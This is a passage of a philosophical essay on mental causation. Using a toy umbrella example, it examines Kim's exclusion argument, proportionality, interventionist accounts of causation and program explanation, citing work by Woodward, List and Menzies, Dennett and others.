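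Two properties that share a power may not both exercise it. Schroer's *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* imagines a building that would collapse in any earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, and that does collapse in one of magnitude 5.4. Being "5 or more" and being "exactly 5.4" both seem to include the power to destroy the building. If causation is dependence, only "5 or more" counts as the cause, because an earthquake of 5.3 would also have destroyed it. But Schroer thinks exclusion was never a problem on this account of causation, which would make the subset view unnecessary. If causation is production, what matters is where the energy came from, so the exact magnitude can be a cause too. The subset view then fails, because two causes seem to produce one collapse.

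The argument about production overlooks the possibility that the two properties literally share a power. If they do, energy is delivered only once, and we have described the earthquake that delivered it in two ways. But this reply assumes that we can count powers, so it still requires the commitment Bennett identifies.

### The power to induce sleep

Many nonreductive physicalists are functionalists, who define a mental state by what typically causes it and what it typically causes. This explains why different brain states can realise the same belief, but it also creates a difficulty. Molière made fun of a would-be doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is an empty explanation because a dormitive virtue is just a power to induce sleep. If believing it is raining is partly a matter of being in a state that makes people take umbrellas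 if they want to stay dry, then "she took her umbrella because she believed it was raining" may be just as empty.

One version of the objection is that a cause and its effect must each be able to occur without the other, whereas a functional state is defined by its effects. Beebee thinks functionalists can reply that pain only *typically* makes people wince. On a good day, she can have a blood test and hardly wince, although it still hurts.

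Beebee thinks a related objection is harder to answer. A "letter-maker" is anything in a state that typically results from her being at the computer and typically makes a letter appear on her screen. Her cat, Fang, wanders across the desk looking for affection and steps on the "k" key, which makes him a letter-maker. The "k" appeared because he put his paw on the key, and saying that his being a letter-maker also helped would count one cause twice. Beebee argues that the same is true of functional mental properties. She also argues that defining causation as dependence doesn't solve the problem, because the "k" depends on Fang's being a letter-maker even though that didn't cause it.

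Louise Antony has suggested that a word like "pain" picks out the same property as a long list of physical alternatives, and that we can take the property seriously because the word supports reliable predictions. Beebee answers that the word "fatal" also supports reliable predictions, since fatal accidents reliably kill people, but nobody dies *because* an accident was fatal. The same goes for being in a "low" state.

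A better reply starts from the fact that a belief alone doesn't determine what someone does. If the woman wanted to feel the rain on her face, the same belief would lead her to leave the umbrella at home. The power to make her take an umbrella therefore comes from combining the belief with a particular desire, and isn't part of what it is to believe that it is raining. Either state could combine with others to produce quite different actions. Yates, who develops a proposal along these lines, treats mental states as dispositions of the components of a psychological mechanism. He argues that they do causal work by giving the whole person further dispositions. Similarly, what the parts of a clock do explains why the clock keeps time, and this explanation is informative because no single part has the power to keep time.

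This seems a good answer to the charge of emptiness. "Dormitive virtue" repeats what we wanted to explain, while the belief and the desire tell us how the disposition to take an umbrella arises. The answer is less decisive against Kim. Yates agrees that physical realisers ultimately ground all these dispositions, so Kim can ask why we should count the mental ones as causes.

Beebee's standard may also be too strict. Lewis, whose account of events she adopts, allowed that "neuron" and "firing" might be names for whatever does a certain job. In that case, being a burst of neural firing would be no more relevant to the movement of the woman's hand than being a belief, and we would have to look for something more physical still. The standard would then rule out neuroscience along with psychology, so it wouldn't show that reasons are especially suspect.

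Beebee thinks we could accept this result. Even if being a belief has no causal relevance, the *event* we call a belief still causes things, and citing the belief still explains an action in Lewis's undemanding sense. For example, saying that someone cried "ouch" because he was in pain rules out that he was acting in a play, looking for sympathy, or obeying a kidnapper's order.

The information is useful in practice too. In Beebee's example, Sally is getting ready too slowly because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, when it leaves in twenty minutes. A friend who knows this can hurry her up by showing her the timetable, without knowing anything about her neurons.

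On this account, a reason can explain an action without itself being causally relevant. On the identity theory, the reason has effects but explains nothing beyond what the brain state explains. Yet most of the explanations Beebee preserves are useful because we know so little about brains. Someone who had a complete description of Sally's brain, and could tell which beliefs it realised, would not need to be told that she was wrong about the train.

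## Can a reason make the difference when its realiser was already sufficient?

A complete description of Sally's brain would account for her slowness, but most of the detail would be irrelevant. She would have been just as slow with a few molecules in slightly different places. On one view of causation, a cause has to make a difference to its effect, so her exact brain state was not the cause of her slowness, even though it was sufficient for it. A sufficient condition may make no difference. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, that is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but he wouldn't have got pregnant without it either. Perhaps the belief that it is raining makes a difference to whether the woman takes her umbrella, and the belief's realiser does not.

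### Neither too specific nor too general

Yablo's principle is that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect. His 1992 example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else, who sees a scarlet target and pecks. As with the driver at the traffic light, "scarlet" is too specific and "coloured" is too general, so Yablo holds that the target's being red caused the peck.

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* explains how he made this precise. Red "screens off" scarlet from the pecking if Sophie would still have pecked had the target been red without being scarlet. A property is *enough* for an effect if it screens off all the more specific versions of itself, and it is *required* if no more general version screens it off. Red is both enough and required for the pecking. Scarlet is not required, because red screens it off, and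 being coloured is not enough.

These definitions are made for pairs like red and scarlet, and it is doubtful that a belief and its realiser are such a pair. Menzies (2006), in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, argued that the comparison has less force than Yablo thought, but that it points towards a better answer based on contrasts. Three years later List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, gave a test that doesn't need the comparison. It sets the same two conditions as Zhong and Pernu's later test, and a difference-maker must meet both:

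- *Presence*: in every relevantly similar situation with the cause, the effect occurs.
- *Absence*: in every relevantly similar situation without the cause, the effect does not occur.

Their example is a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams and cures everyone who takes 150 or more. A patient takes 150 and recovers. "He took more than 50" fails the presence condition, because patients on 100 stay ill. "He took exactly 150" fails the absence condition, because patients on 200 recover too. "He took at least 150" meets both.

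The same test works on the eight-state world, where the effect is that the woman takes her umbrella.

| Candidate cause | Presence: does she always take the umbrella with it? | Absence: does she always leave it without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Being in state 1 | Yes | No: 2, 3 and 4 also lead to taking it |
| Being in state 1 or 2 | Yes | No: 3 and 4 also lead to taking it |
| Having the reason (1 to 4) | Yes | Yes |
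| Being in any state from 1 to 6 | No: 5 and 6 lead to leaving it | Yes |

Only the reason makes the difference to the kind of path she takes. If the effect is instead that she ends up in the exact path *c*, only state 1, her exact state, makes the difference. The reason doesn't cause that effect on Zhong and Pernu's test either.

Computer scientists have found a general rule for grouping states in this way. Chalupka and colleagues developed it to work out which feature of an image causes a behaviour, such as a self-driving car's stopping at a red light, when all they have to start from is pixels. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects their rule with Yablo's idea. Two starting states belong in the same group if and only if setting the system to either one would give every outcome *y* the same probability:

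P(*Y* = *y* | do(*x*₁)) = P(*Y* = *y* | do(*x*₂))

Here "do(*x*)" means that something sets the state to *x*, not just that we observe the state to be *x*. If *Y* is taking or leaving the umbrella, the rule puts states 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in another. If *Y* is the exact later state, the rule puts each of the eight states in its own group. The right grouping therefore depends on what we want to explain. But the rule doesn't name the groups, so it gives no reason to prefer the description "she believed it was raining" to "she was in a low state".

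### Which cause excludes which?

If causes are difference-makers, Kim's exclusion principle is false. State 1 is sufficient for the agent to take the umbrella, yet the reason that supervenes on it makes the difference to whether the agent does so. Kim would reply that by causation he meant production, but List and Menzies complain that he never explained what production is.

They then consider a more careful principle, which says that a mental state and its realiser never both *make the difference* to the same effect. Suppose that in some of the situations most like the actual one, the woman has the same belief with a different realiser. If the belief makes the difference, the presence condition implies that she takes the umbrella in those situations. If the actual realiser makes the difference, the absence condition implies that she leaves it. She can't do both, so the belief and the realiser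 can't both be causes.

Whether the belief or its realiser causes the action depends on what the agent would do if the belief were realised differently. If she would still take the umbrella, the connection between belief and action is *realisation-insensitive*, and the belief excludes the realiser as a cause. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion. Exclusion can also go upwards, as Kim expected. If trainers had taught Sophie the pigeon to peck only at crimson things, a target's being crimson, rather than its being red, would make the difference to whether she pecked.

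The belief and its realiser can both be causes if the connection is *realisation-sensitive*, meaning that the effect would disappear if the belief had a different realiser. Suppose that, by law, only state 1 led to taking the umbrella, and that states 2 to 4 were very remote possibilities. In all the nearest situations in which she had the belief, she would be in state 1 and would take the umbrella. In the nearest situations without state 1, she would leave it. The belief and state 1 would then each meet both conditions.

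Kim regarded his principle as close to an analytic truth. List and Menzies conclude that even the careful version is true of only some systems, so we have to look at each system to find out whether it holds.

The result also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. List and Menzies defend their choice by citing the philosopher of science James Woodward, who discusses an example of Lewis's. Lewis imagines writing a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. A disappointed rival takes a post in a distant city, where she marries and has children, and eventually one of her descendants dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived, and so would never have died. But few of us would say that the letter caused the death. Woodward explains that countless small changes, such as the rival leaving a party earlier, would have broken the connection between the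 letter and the death. A shot at point-blank range would have killed its victim despite almost any such change, so we readily call it a cause.

List and Menzies think we expect mental causes to be similarly robust, so that a belief should keep its usual effects when its realiser varies a little. They seem right about what we expect, but only evidence about brains can show whether beliefs and intentions are robust in this way.

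### Predicting where a monkey will reach

Their evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech published in 2004. The researchers recorded individual neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region, a brain area that encodes plans to reach for a particular target. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The long-term aim was to help paralysed people control devices by intending to move, and by 2015 the laboratory had reported that a paralysed man could control a robotic arm through electrodes in his parietal cortex.

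List and Menzies emphasise that the signals were average firing rates. Neurons can fire in many sequences and still have the same average rate, so an intention to reach for one target can have many realisers at the level of single neurons. If the actual sequence had not occurred, they argue, another with the same average would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. They conclude that the intention, rather than the exact sequence, caused the reach.

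The experiment supports this only indirectly. The researchers identified the monkeys' intentions from their reaches, so they couldn't independently check whether the intentions led to the reaches. They also didn't replace one firing sequence with another to see whether the reach stayed the same. But if the exact sequence mattered a lot, a program that used only averages should have done much worse.

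A more serious difficulty is that the average firing pattern is itself neural. If it occurs when and only when the intention does in all the relevant situations, it meets the presence and absence conditions just as well. The experiment therefore supports a coarse description over a fine one, but gives no reason to prefer a mental description to a neural one. Downwards exclusion would not rule out a neuroscientist's explanation of the reach by the average pattern.

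### What an intervention is

Woodward set out a more experimental account of causation in 2003. On this *interventionist* account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability, even if no human could carry out the intervention.

The definition of a direct cause is relative to a set of variables. X is a *direct cause* of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while further interventions held all the other variables in the set fixed. An *intervention* on X with respect to Y has to meet four requirements:

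- It causes X to change.
- It overrides all the other causes of X.
- It affects Y only through X.
- It is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route that doesn't go through X.

Suppose the woman's flatmate tosses a coin each morning before she looks outside. He tells her it is raining if the coin lands heads and dry if it lands tails, and she believes him. If she takes her umbrella after heads and leaves it after tails, her belief seems to be a cause of her taking it. He would spoil the test if he also put the umbrella in her hand, because he would then affect the outcome other than through her belief. He would also spoil it if he ignored the coin and reported rain whenever her mother was coming to visit, since she might take the umbrella to please her mother.

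Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives an example from research on nerve cells. The voltage across a cell's membrane affects the channels in the membrane that let charged particles through, and the flow of those particles affects the voltage. To measure how the channels respond to voltage alone, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels do. Woodward counts the voltage as a higher-level cause with lower-level effects, because it belongs to the whole membrane and the channels are parts of the membrane.

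Woodward requires such a cause to have the same effect, or nearly the same effect, however it is realised. For a given voltage across the membrane, the channels should respond in nearly the same way however the individual charges are arranged. This requirement resembles List and Menzies's realisation-insensitivity, but Woodward draws a weaker conclusion from it. He claims only that we lose nothing by citing the voltage, not that a description of the individual charges would be a worse explanation, let alone that the charges have no effects.

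By his definition of a cause, the woman's micro-state also causes her to take the umbrella, because moving her from state 1 to state 5 would make her leave it. State 1 failed List and Menzies's test only because they compared being in state 1 with not being in it, and the nearest alternatives are states 2 to 4, in which she still takes it.

### Changing a belief while holding the brain still

The flatmate's experiment doesn't meet Woodward's original requirements, and Baumgartner argues in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* that no experiment on a belief could meet them.

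Causal closure implies that the movement of the woman's hand has a physical cause, presumably the belief's realiser. The realiser doesn't *cause* the belief, so its causal route to her hand doesn't go through the belief. An intervention on the belief would therefore have to be independent of the realiser. But supervenience rules that out. In the toy world, she can't stop believing that it is raining without leaving states 1 to 4. So no intervention on her belief is possible, and the belief doesn't cause her hand to move by Woodward's definitions.

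Leaving the realiser out of the model doesn't help, because an intervention has to be independent of all the other causes of the effect, including any the model omits. Woodward has good reason to require this, since an experimenter could otherwise mistake two effects of a common cause for a cause and its effect.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this kind hold the wrong things fixed. A researcher who tests a drug can't give it to patients while keeping its chemical ingredients out of their bodies, but nobody concludes that the drug does nothing. Woodward therefore excludes a variable's supervenience base from what an intervention on that variable must hold fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, says that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its realiser at the same time, and that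 the realiser is not a confounder (a separate factor that could distort the result).

His other comparison is with total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds. Low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol helps to prevent it. Nobody could test the effects of the total by changing it while holding both kinds fixed.

Baumgartner answers that total cholesterol is just this sum, whereas nonreductive physicalists deny that a belief is just its realiser. If the belief and its realiser are distinct, the realiser might still be distorting the result. He later added that if every intervention changes both, no experiment can show whether the belief causes the effect, the realiser does, or both do.

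That seems correct. The coin-tossing experiment would come out the same if Kim were right, so it can't refute him. But no trial could separate a drug from its chemistry either, and it would be strange to withhold judgement on whether any drug works until philosophers had settled how the two are related. Woodward's exemption fits the way scientists test causes. It allows for mental causation but doesn't prove that the belief contributes anything of its own.

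The cholesterol example also shows that a higher-level variable is a bad choice when its effect varies with how it is realised. A rise in total cholesterol could be harmful or protective, depending on which kind has risen. The woman's reason has a uniform effect in the toy world, because all four of its realisers lead her to take the umbrella.

### An exclusion argument without closure

Baumgartner's argument relies on closure to supply a rival cause. *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya 2024) presents a stronger version that assumes only that mental states supervene on physical states and are not identical to them. This version therefore threatens even dualists who accept supervenience. It also satisfies Woodward's (2015) restriction that a causal model should include only variables that we could in principle set independently of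 one another, because no single model in the argument contains both the belief and its realiser.

The argument starts by supposing that the woman's belief causes some effect, such as her decision to take the umbrella.

1. Some possible intervention on the belief would then change her decision.
2. If we replace the belief with its realiser in the model, the realiser also turns out to cause the decision, because setting the realiser also settles what she believes.
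3. The same replacement shows that whatever changes the belief also causes a change in the realiser, since the belief can't change without it.
4. The supposed intervention therefore reaches the decision by two routes, one through the belief and one through the realiser, and it can't use one without the other.
5. But an intervention on the belief must not change a cause of the decision that lies on another route. So it wasn't an intervention after all, which contradicts the first step.

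If the argument works, beliefs cause neither movements nor decisions. But the argument doesn't depend on beliefs being mental. If a gas's temperature supervenes on the motion of its molecules without being identical to it, then by the same steps, heating a sealed container doesn't raise the pressure by raising the temperature. So it is more likely that the definition of an intervention is too strict than that none of these higher-level properties cause anything.

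Gebharter and Sekatskaya keep the definition and weaken supervenience instead. On their *probabilistic* version, every mental state still has a physical realiser, but the physical state only affects the chances of different mental states. In their example, four physical states give a person a 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% chance of being in a certain mental state. Someone in any of the first three could be in that mental state or another one. One can therefore change the mental state without changing the physical state, which blocks the argument at its third step.

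They defend the change by comparing it with a change in how philosophers think about causation. Philosophers once thought that causes must guarantee their effects, and many now accept causes that only make their effects more likely. They suggest that supervenience might be loosened in the same way. But we have plenty of evidence of chancy causes, and no comparable evidence that two people could be physically alike in every respect, surroundings included, while only one of them believed it was raining. Carl Craver considered the same idea in 2017 and thought it conceivable but not well motivated.

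It also does little to help the belief move her hand. Suppose state 1 gives the woman a 75% chance of believing that it is raining. If state 1 leads to *c* whether or not she believes it, the belief makes no difference to her hand. If the belief does make a difference, state 1 was not sufficient for *c*, and closure fails. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept this reasoning and suggest either giving up closure or holding that mental states cause only other mental states. On the second view, her belief could change her decision but not what her hand did.

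### Does the movement lose its physical cause?

Closure is also a problem for List and Menzies. If the woman's belief excludes its realiser, her hand's movement seems to have no physical cause. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that closure would then fail in nearly every case of mental causation, and they consider three replies.

The boldest response is to accept the result. Menzies came close to this when he wrote that "physical effects need not always have physical difference-making causes". Bermúdez and Cahen think no physicalist can agree, because accepting closure is a large part of what makes someone a physicalist.

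Another reply is that mental causes are always realisation-sensitive, so the belief and its realiser both count as causes. But then the belief would lose its effect whenever its realiser changed slightly. That would leave little of multiple realisation, the main reason for distinguishing beliefs from their realisers.

The most promising reply is that closure requires only a *sufficient* physical state, which need not make the difference. State 1 is sufficient for everything the woman's hand does. Bermúdez and Cahen object that closure is supposed to support the completeness of physics, the claim that we never have to go outside physics to explain a physical effect. If we explain the movement by its difference-making cause, we have to mention the belief, which isn't physical. If we explain it by state 1, we have to give up the idea that an effect would not have happened without whatever explains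 it, since state 2 would also have moved her hand.

This objection leaves out coarser physical explanations. The movement would not have happened if she had been in none of states 1 to 4, and "in one of states 1 to 4" is a physical condition, though a clumsy one. If the four states share a pattern of average firing, as the monkeys' intentions seem to, the condition can be described more neatly by that pattern. Such a pattern is sufficient for the movement and also makes the difference to it, so physics need not be incomplete.

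But then the belief is not the only difference-maker. It excludes only a rival cause that was specified in too much detail. By List and Menzies's own reasoning, the belief and the shared pattern can both be causes, because no nearby situation has one without the other.

Cai (2018), in *Causal Exclusion and Causal Autonomism*, mentions another way to keep closure by pairing causes and effects by level, much as Zhong and Pernu do. On this view, a monkey's exact neural firing causes an exact bodily movement, while its intention causes the action that this movement realises. The proposal faces the same difficulty as theirs, because "her fingers close round the handle" describes a physical effect that is still coarse enough for the reason to make the difference to it.

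### A condition on causes or a virtue of explanations?

All of this assumes that a state must be proportional to an effect to cause it, which many philosophers doubt. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a quantity Y that depends on another quantity X, where X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. If X is in fact 3, it seems true that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have given the same result. By the same reasoning, state 1 did cause the woman to take her umbrella.

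In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward agrees with them. He distinguishes false causal claims from true ones that leave something out. "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured" wrongly implies that she would peck at a green one. "She pecked because it was scarlet" is true, but omits that she would have pecked at other shades of red. Proportionality is then a matter of degree, and it makes one true causal claim better than another.

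McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends the stricter view that causes must be proportional to their effects. A standard objection is that this view makes ordinary causal claims false. We say that Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but he would also have died if he had eaten the leaves, so drinking it seems too specific to be the cause. McDonald replies that we normally take the alternative to be his not drinking hemlock, and don't consider the possibility that he ate it. Given those alternatives, drinking it is proportional to his death.

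This saves the ordinary claim, but it makes what caused his death depend on which alternatives we have in mind. The same is true of the umbrella case. Suppose the woman would have taken the umbrella to please her mother if she hadn't believed it was raining. Her belief then fails the absence condition, even though she took the umbrella because of the rain. List and Menzies set aside cases with back-up causes like this one, but people often have more than one reason to do something. If proportionality were a strict condition on causes, it would rule out many reasons along with their realisers.

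Interventionism also faces a difficulty over which variables to use. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that it doesn't reliably favour the explanations we want, and that attempts to repair it can favour ones so general that they are nearly empty. Suppose we describe targets only as scarlet or cyan. Sophie pecks at every scarlet target and at no cyan one, so this variable matches her pecking just as well as "red or not red" does. McDonald answers that the values of a variable must cover all the relevant possibilities, and most targets could have been some other colour. Scarlet and cyan would be enough only if, say, the targets came from a factory that made no other colours. Similarly, "state 1 or state 5" perfectly matches taking or leaving the umbrella, but it leaves out the other six states.

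This answer does less to rule out explanations that are too general. "She was in some state that leads to taking umbrellas" covers every state that could have led her to take one, so it meets both the presence and absence conditions even if she had back-up reasons, but it explains almost nothing. We can use proportionality to decide how much detail to leave out, but a good explanation must also add something that we couldn't have worked out from the description of the effect.

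If proportionality is only a virtue of explanations, List and Menzies lose their argument that the realiser is not a cause. This does little to threaten the causal role of the woman's reason, since Kim's argument requires the realiser to be the *only* cause, and on Woodward's account both can be causes. The reason also keeps an advantage as an explanation. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* argues that the proportional claim is more informative, since if red targets make Sophie peck, it follows that scarlet ones do, but not the other way round. Similarly, if having the reason leads the woman to take her umbrella however it is realised, it follows that state 1 leads her to take it, but we can't infer from state 1 alone what states 2 to 4 lead her to do. The advantage disappears for someone who already knows where all eight states lead.

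## Why does a body governed by physics move between states that make sense together?

Someone who knows where all eight states lead can still ask why they lead there. All four states that realise the woman's reason lead to her taking her umbrella, which is the sensible thing to do. The laws of physics contain nothing about umbrellas or good sense. So physics may seem to explain each change in her body without explaining why the changes result in reasonable behaviour.

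A contributor to an online philosophy forum gives a clear informal version of this argument. Pierre-Normand, in *Can Rational Agency Survive in a Physically Closed World?*, accepts causal closure and supervenience but denies that they make reasons redundant. With P and Q again standing for the brain states that realise the woman's belief and her intention, the argument runs like this:

1. The laws of physics take P to Q.
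2. Given her wish to stay dry, it is reasonable to go from the belief to the intention.
3. The laws govern particles and electrical signals. No law requires an intention to take an umbrella to follow an awareness of rain.
4. So physics alone does not explain why P leads to a state that realises the very intention her belief gives her reason to form.
5. Other realisers of the belief would also have led to realisers of the intention. What they have in common is the belief, so the belief explains why they converge.

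Pierre-Normand concludes that Q "had to" realise the intention because the two mental states are rationally connected, not because of physics.

The essay's example is a chess computer that moves its bishop. One arrangement of voltages in its transistors leads to another, which sends the signal for the move, and an engineer could trace every step. The signal is for a bishop move because the first arrangement realises a stage at which the program's search has selected that move as best. A different program on different chips could reach the same move, although the currents in the two machines might have nothing in common.

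A sceptic might object that the computer's ability to play chess comes from its programmer, and that talk of "the best move" is just a convenient way to describe electronics. Pierre-Normand replies that a person's rationality, unlike the computer's, is the person's own, but he still thinks the chess computer is enough to refute Kim.

The first three steps are hard to object to. The fourth is ambiguous, because "why P leads to a state of that kind" could be a question about P alone or about all the physical states that can realise the belief.

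### A peg, two boxes and some dominoes

Philosophers have made similar arguments about things much simpler than people. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam described a square peg, slightly less than an inch across, and a board with two holes, one an inch square and the other round and an inch wide. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could deduce this by working out how every particle in the peg and the board would move. Putnam thought the deduction would not be an explanation, because it would bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The relevant facts are that the peg and the board are rigid and that the peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner. The result would be the same if the peg were oak or steel.

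Sober replied to Putnam in 1999 that the geometric explanation doesn't make the particle explanation false or unimportant. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, thinks this reply is decisive. Saying that the particles explain nothing does seem too strong, since they account for each collision between the peg and the rim of the hole.

The physical details help much less in a fable by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which began as a reply to a talk Kim gave at Harvard in 1990. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) describes two boxes joined by a wire. Pressing button *a* on one box makes a red light flash on the other, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 ones and zeros. The second box contains an ordinary computer, and they can trace exactly how any particular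 string makes it turn on a light. But they cannot find what the strings that turn on the red light have in common, or tell what a new string will do without running it through the computer. When they alter a digit in a string, an amber light nearly always comes on instead.

Eventually the two programmers who built the boxes explain how they work. Each box contains a huge database of facts. Button *a* makes the first box send an English sentence that is true according to its database, and button *b* makes it send a false one. The second box checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true, green for false, and amber for anything that isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can make a string that triggers the red light by encoding "Whales don't fly".

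Dennett admits that some description of the digits alone, which he calls "godforsaken and utterly inscrutable", must also pick out the red strings, since the computer responds to nothing else. He also allows that "true" is only roughly right, because some of the supposed facts in the databases have turned out to be false. He claims that if we leave out meaning and truth, we have no compact description that would let us produce new examples.

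If we know that the woman believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, we can work out what she is likely to do in cases that nobody has listed. If her umbrella is broken, for example, she will probably look for a raincoat or wait for the rain to stop. Calling her state "low" would not let us do this, because we can only find out whether a state is low by looking it up in the list from 1 to 4.

*Going loopy over consciousness*, Physics World's review of Douglas Hofstadter's *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), describes the book's example of a computer made of toppling dominoes that looks for the factors of a number. When someone gives it 641, one particular domino stays standing. We could explain this by saying that the domino next to it never fell, but Hofstadter suggests a better explanation, that 641 is prime. The reviewer sees "no escape from this argument" and thinks it arbitrary to treat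 microphysical explanations as more fundamental. But the reviewer also complains that Hofstadter later disowns the argument, on the grounds that physical law alone is enough to determine how matter behaves.

"Because 641 is prime" is more informative than the remark about the neighbouring domino, because it implies that the domino would also have stayed up for 643, which is prime, but not for 642. But this explanation depends on somebody having laid out the dominoes correctly. If one of the chains branched in the wrong place, 641 would still be prime, but the domino might fall. Similarly, the rain would be just as good a reason for the woman to take her umbrella if her nerves were so badly connected that she never picked one up.

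### Relevant without producing anything

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a general theory of such explanations from the late 1980s. They distinguish properties that are causally *efficacious*, because they help to produce an effect, from properties that are only causally *relevant* to it. In a paper of 1990, they hold that a relevant property F is not efficacious if there is a distinct property G that meets three conditions:

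- F is efficacious in producing the effect only if G is.
- F does not help to produce G, as an earlier link in a causal chain helps to produce a later one.
- F does not combine with G to produce the effect, as two people combine to push a car.

Suppose a fragile glass breaks when someone knocks it. Its fragility could have broken it only if the way its molecules are bonded did. The fragility didn't produce that bonding or help it break the glass. By these conditions, the fragility was not efficacious. But it was still relevant, because a fragile glass must have some structure or other that makes it break easily.

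In another of their examples, water boils in a closed flask and the flask cracks. Particular molecules broke a particular bond in the glass. The water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecules or other would hit the glass hard enough, though it didn't help to push the ones that did. Someone who knows only which molecules did the damage doesn't know that others would soon have cracked the flask if those had missed.

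Jackson and Pettit call this a *program explanation*. A computer program ensures that certain things will happen, although the electronic parts alone make them happen. On their view, the woman's belief and desire similarly ensure that her brain is in some state that will move her hand towards the umbrella, and that state produces the movement.

Pettit's 2017 chapter *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* compares this idea with difference-making. A higher-level property *programs for* an effect if its actual realiser gives rise to the effect and any other possible realiser would have too. It *makes a difference* to the effect if, in addition, its absence programs for the effect's absence.

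Programming is therefore a weaker condition than difference-making, which makes it useful for cases where people have back-up reasons. If the woman would have taken the umbrella anyway to please her mother, her belief about the rain doesn't make the difference, but it still programs for her taking it. Pettit's definition also requires the property's actual realiser to give rise to the effect, so we can use it to answer Davidson's question about which reason she acted on, at least if the two reasons have separate realisers in her brain.

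But properties that explain an outcome badly can also easily program for it. Being in state 1 or 2 programs for taking the umbrella, and so does wearing odd socks while wanting to stay dry and believing that it is raining.

A more common complaint is that accepting program explanation means conceding to Kim that mental properties don't bring anything about. Macdonald and Macdonald (2007) make this complaint in *Beyond Program Explanation*, saying that the account "bites the bullet". They also find it mysterious that the belief could ensure the presence of a suitable brain state without causing it. If the belief and the brain state are two separate events, the most natural way for one to ensure the other is to cause it. If they are a single event, the mystery disappears, but then the belief causes things after all. Macdonald and Macdonald prefer the single-event view.

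Ensuring an outcome without causing it is less mysterious than they suggest. If a dot picture is symmetric, its dots must form one of 32 arrangements, but nobody thinks the symmetry caused the dots to be where they are.

Another, stronger objection of theirs is that the belief usually counts as a cause on accounts like Woodward's, so Jackson and Pettit seem to have no reason to deny this except to avoid overdetermination. If causing means producing, Jackson and Pettit concede Kim's conclusion and deny only that it makes beliefs irrelevant to explanation, but if causing means making a difference, they concede more than they need to.

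The theory may also apply to fewer explanations than its examples suggest. In *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, Bliss and Fernandez argue that it establishes the independence of explanations that cite higher-*level* properties, but not of most explanations that cite higher-*order* ones. A higher-order property is, roughly, the property of having some other property that does a certain job. Functionalists often define beliefs this way, so the limitation could affect explanations that cite an agent's reasons.

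All this assumes that the realisers of a belief tend to produce the right action. Macdonald and Macdonald point out that if this were only luck, every case of mental causation would depend on an enormous coincidence. Pettit replies that evolution and perhaps culture have designed us so that our beliefs have suitable realisers. Macdonald and Macdonald answer that selection works through the effects of the properties it selects, so it is odd to rely on it while denying that beliefs have effects. Either way, program explanation depends on a fact about how the realisers behave that it doesn't supply.

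### When do reasons have laws of their own?

Butterfield describes that fact exactly. He represents the laws of physics by a function T that takes each micro-state to the next, and then sorts the micro-states into classes. The two levels *mesh* if T always takes the members of one class to members of a single class. Applied to reasons and actions, the condition is:

if R(*s*₁) = R(*s*₂), then A(T(*s*₁)) = A(T(*s*₂)).

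Here R(*s*) is the reason that micro-state *s* realises, T(*s*) is the micro-state that follows *s*, and A(T(*s*)) is the action that T(*s*) realises. In words, if two micro-states realise the same reason, the law must take both to micro-states that realise the same action. We can then predict the action from the reason without knowing the micro-state.

The eight-state world meets this condition, but it would be easy to give it a law that doesn't.

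| What the woman has in mind | Original law | Scrambled law |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is raining and wants to stay dry | 1→*c*, 2→*a*, 3→*d*, 4→*b*: she always takes the umbrella | 1→*c*, 2→*e*, 3→*a*, 4→*f*: she takes it from 1 and 3 and leaves it from 2 and 4 |
| Believes it is dry | 5→*g*, 6→*e*, 7→*h*, 8→*f*: she always leaves it | 5→*b*, 6→*g*, 7→*d*, 8→*h*: she takes it from 5 and 7 and leaves it from 6 and 8 |

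Both laws are deterministic, and causal closure holds under both. Each state also realises the same beliefs under either law. But under the scrambled law, if the starting states are equally likely, the woman has an even chance of taking the umbrella whatever she believes about the weather. Someone who could observe only her reasons and actions would think she behaved at random.

So causal closure leaves open whether reasons explain actions. It is compatible both with an agent's reason settling what she does and with it settling nothing.

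The scrambled law is also a problem for Pierre-Normand's claim about what "had to" happen. Rain is just as good a reason for taking an umbrella in the scrambled world, yet from state 2 the woman leaves hers behind. The fact that a belief calls for an action can't be what makes her body carry it out, or it would have done so there too. In the original world, the law takes all four states to the right kind of outcome. The necessity comes from physics, although we need to know which states realise the belief to see the pattern. The essay also suggests that a person's rationality "shapes which physically possible trajectory" her brain follows. If that means choosing among several possible paths, it is wrong about this world, because only one is possible from state 1.

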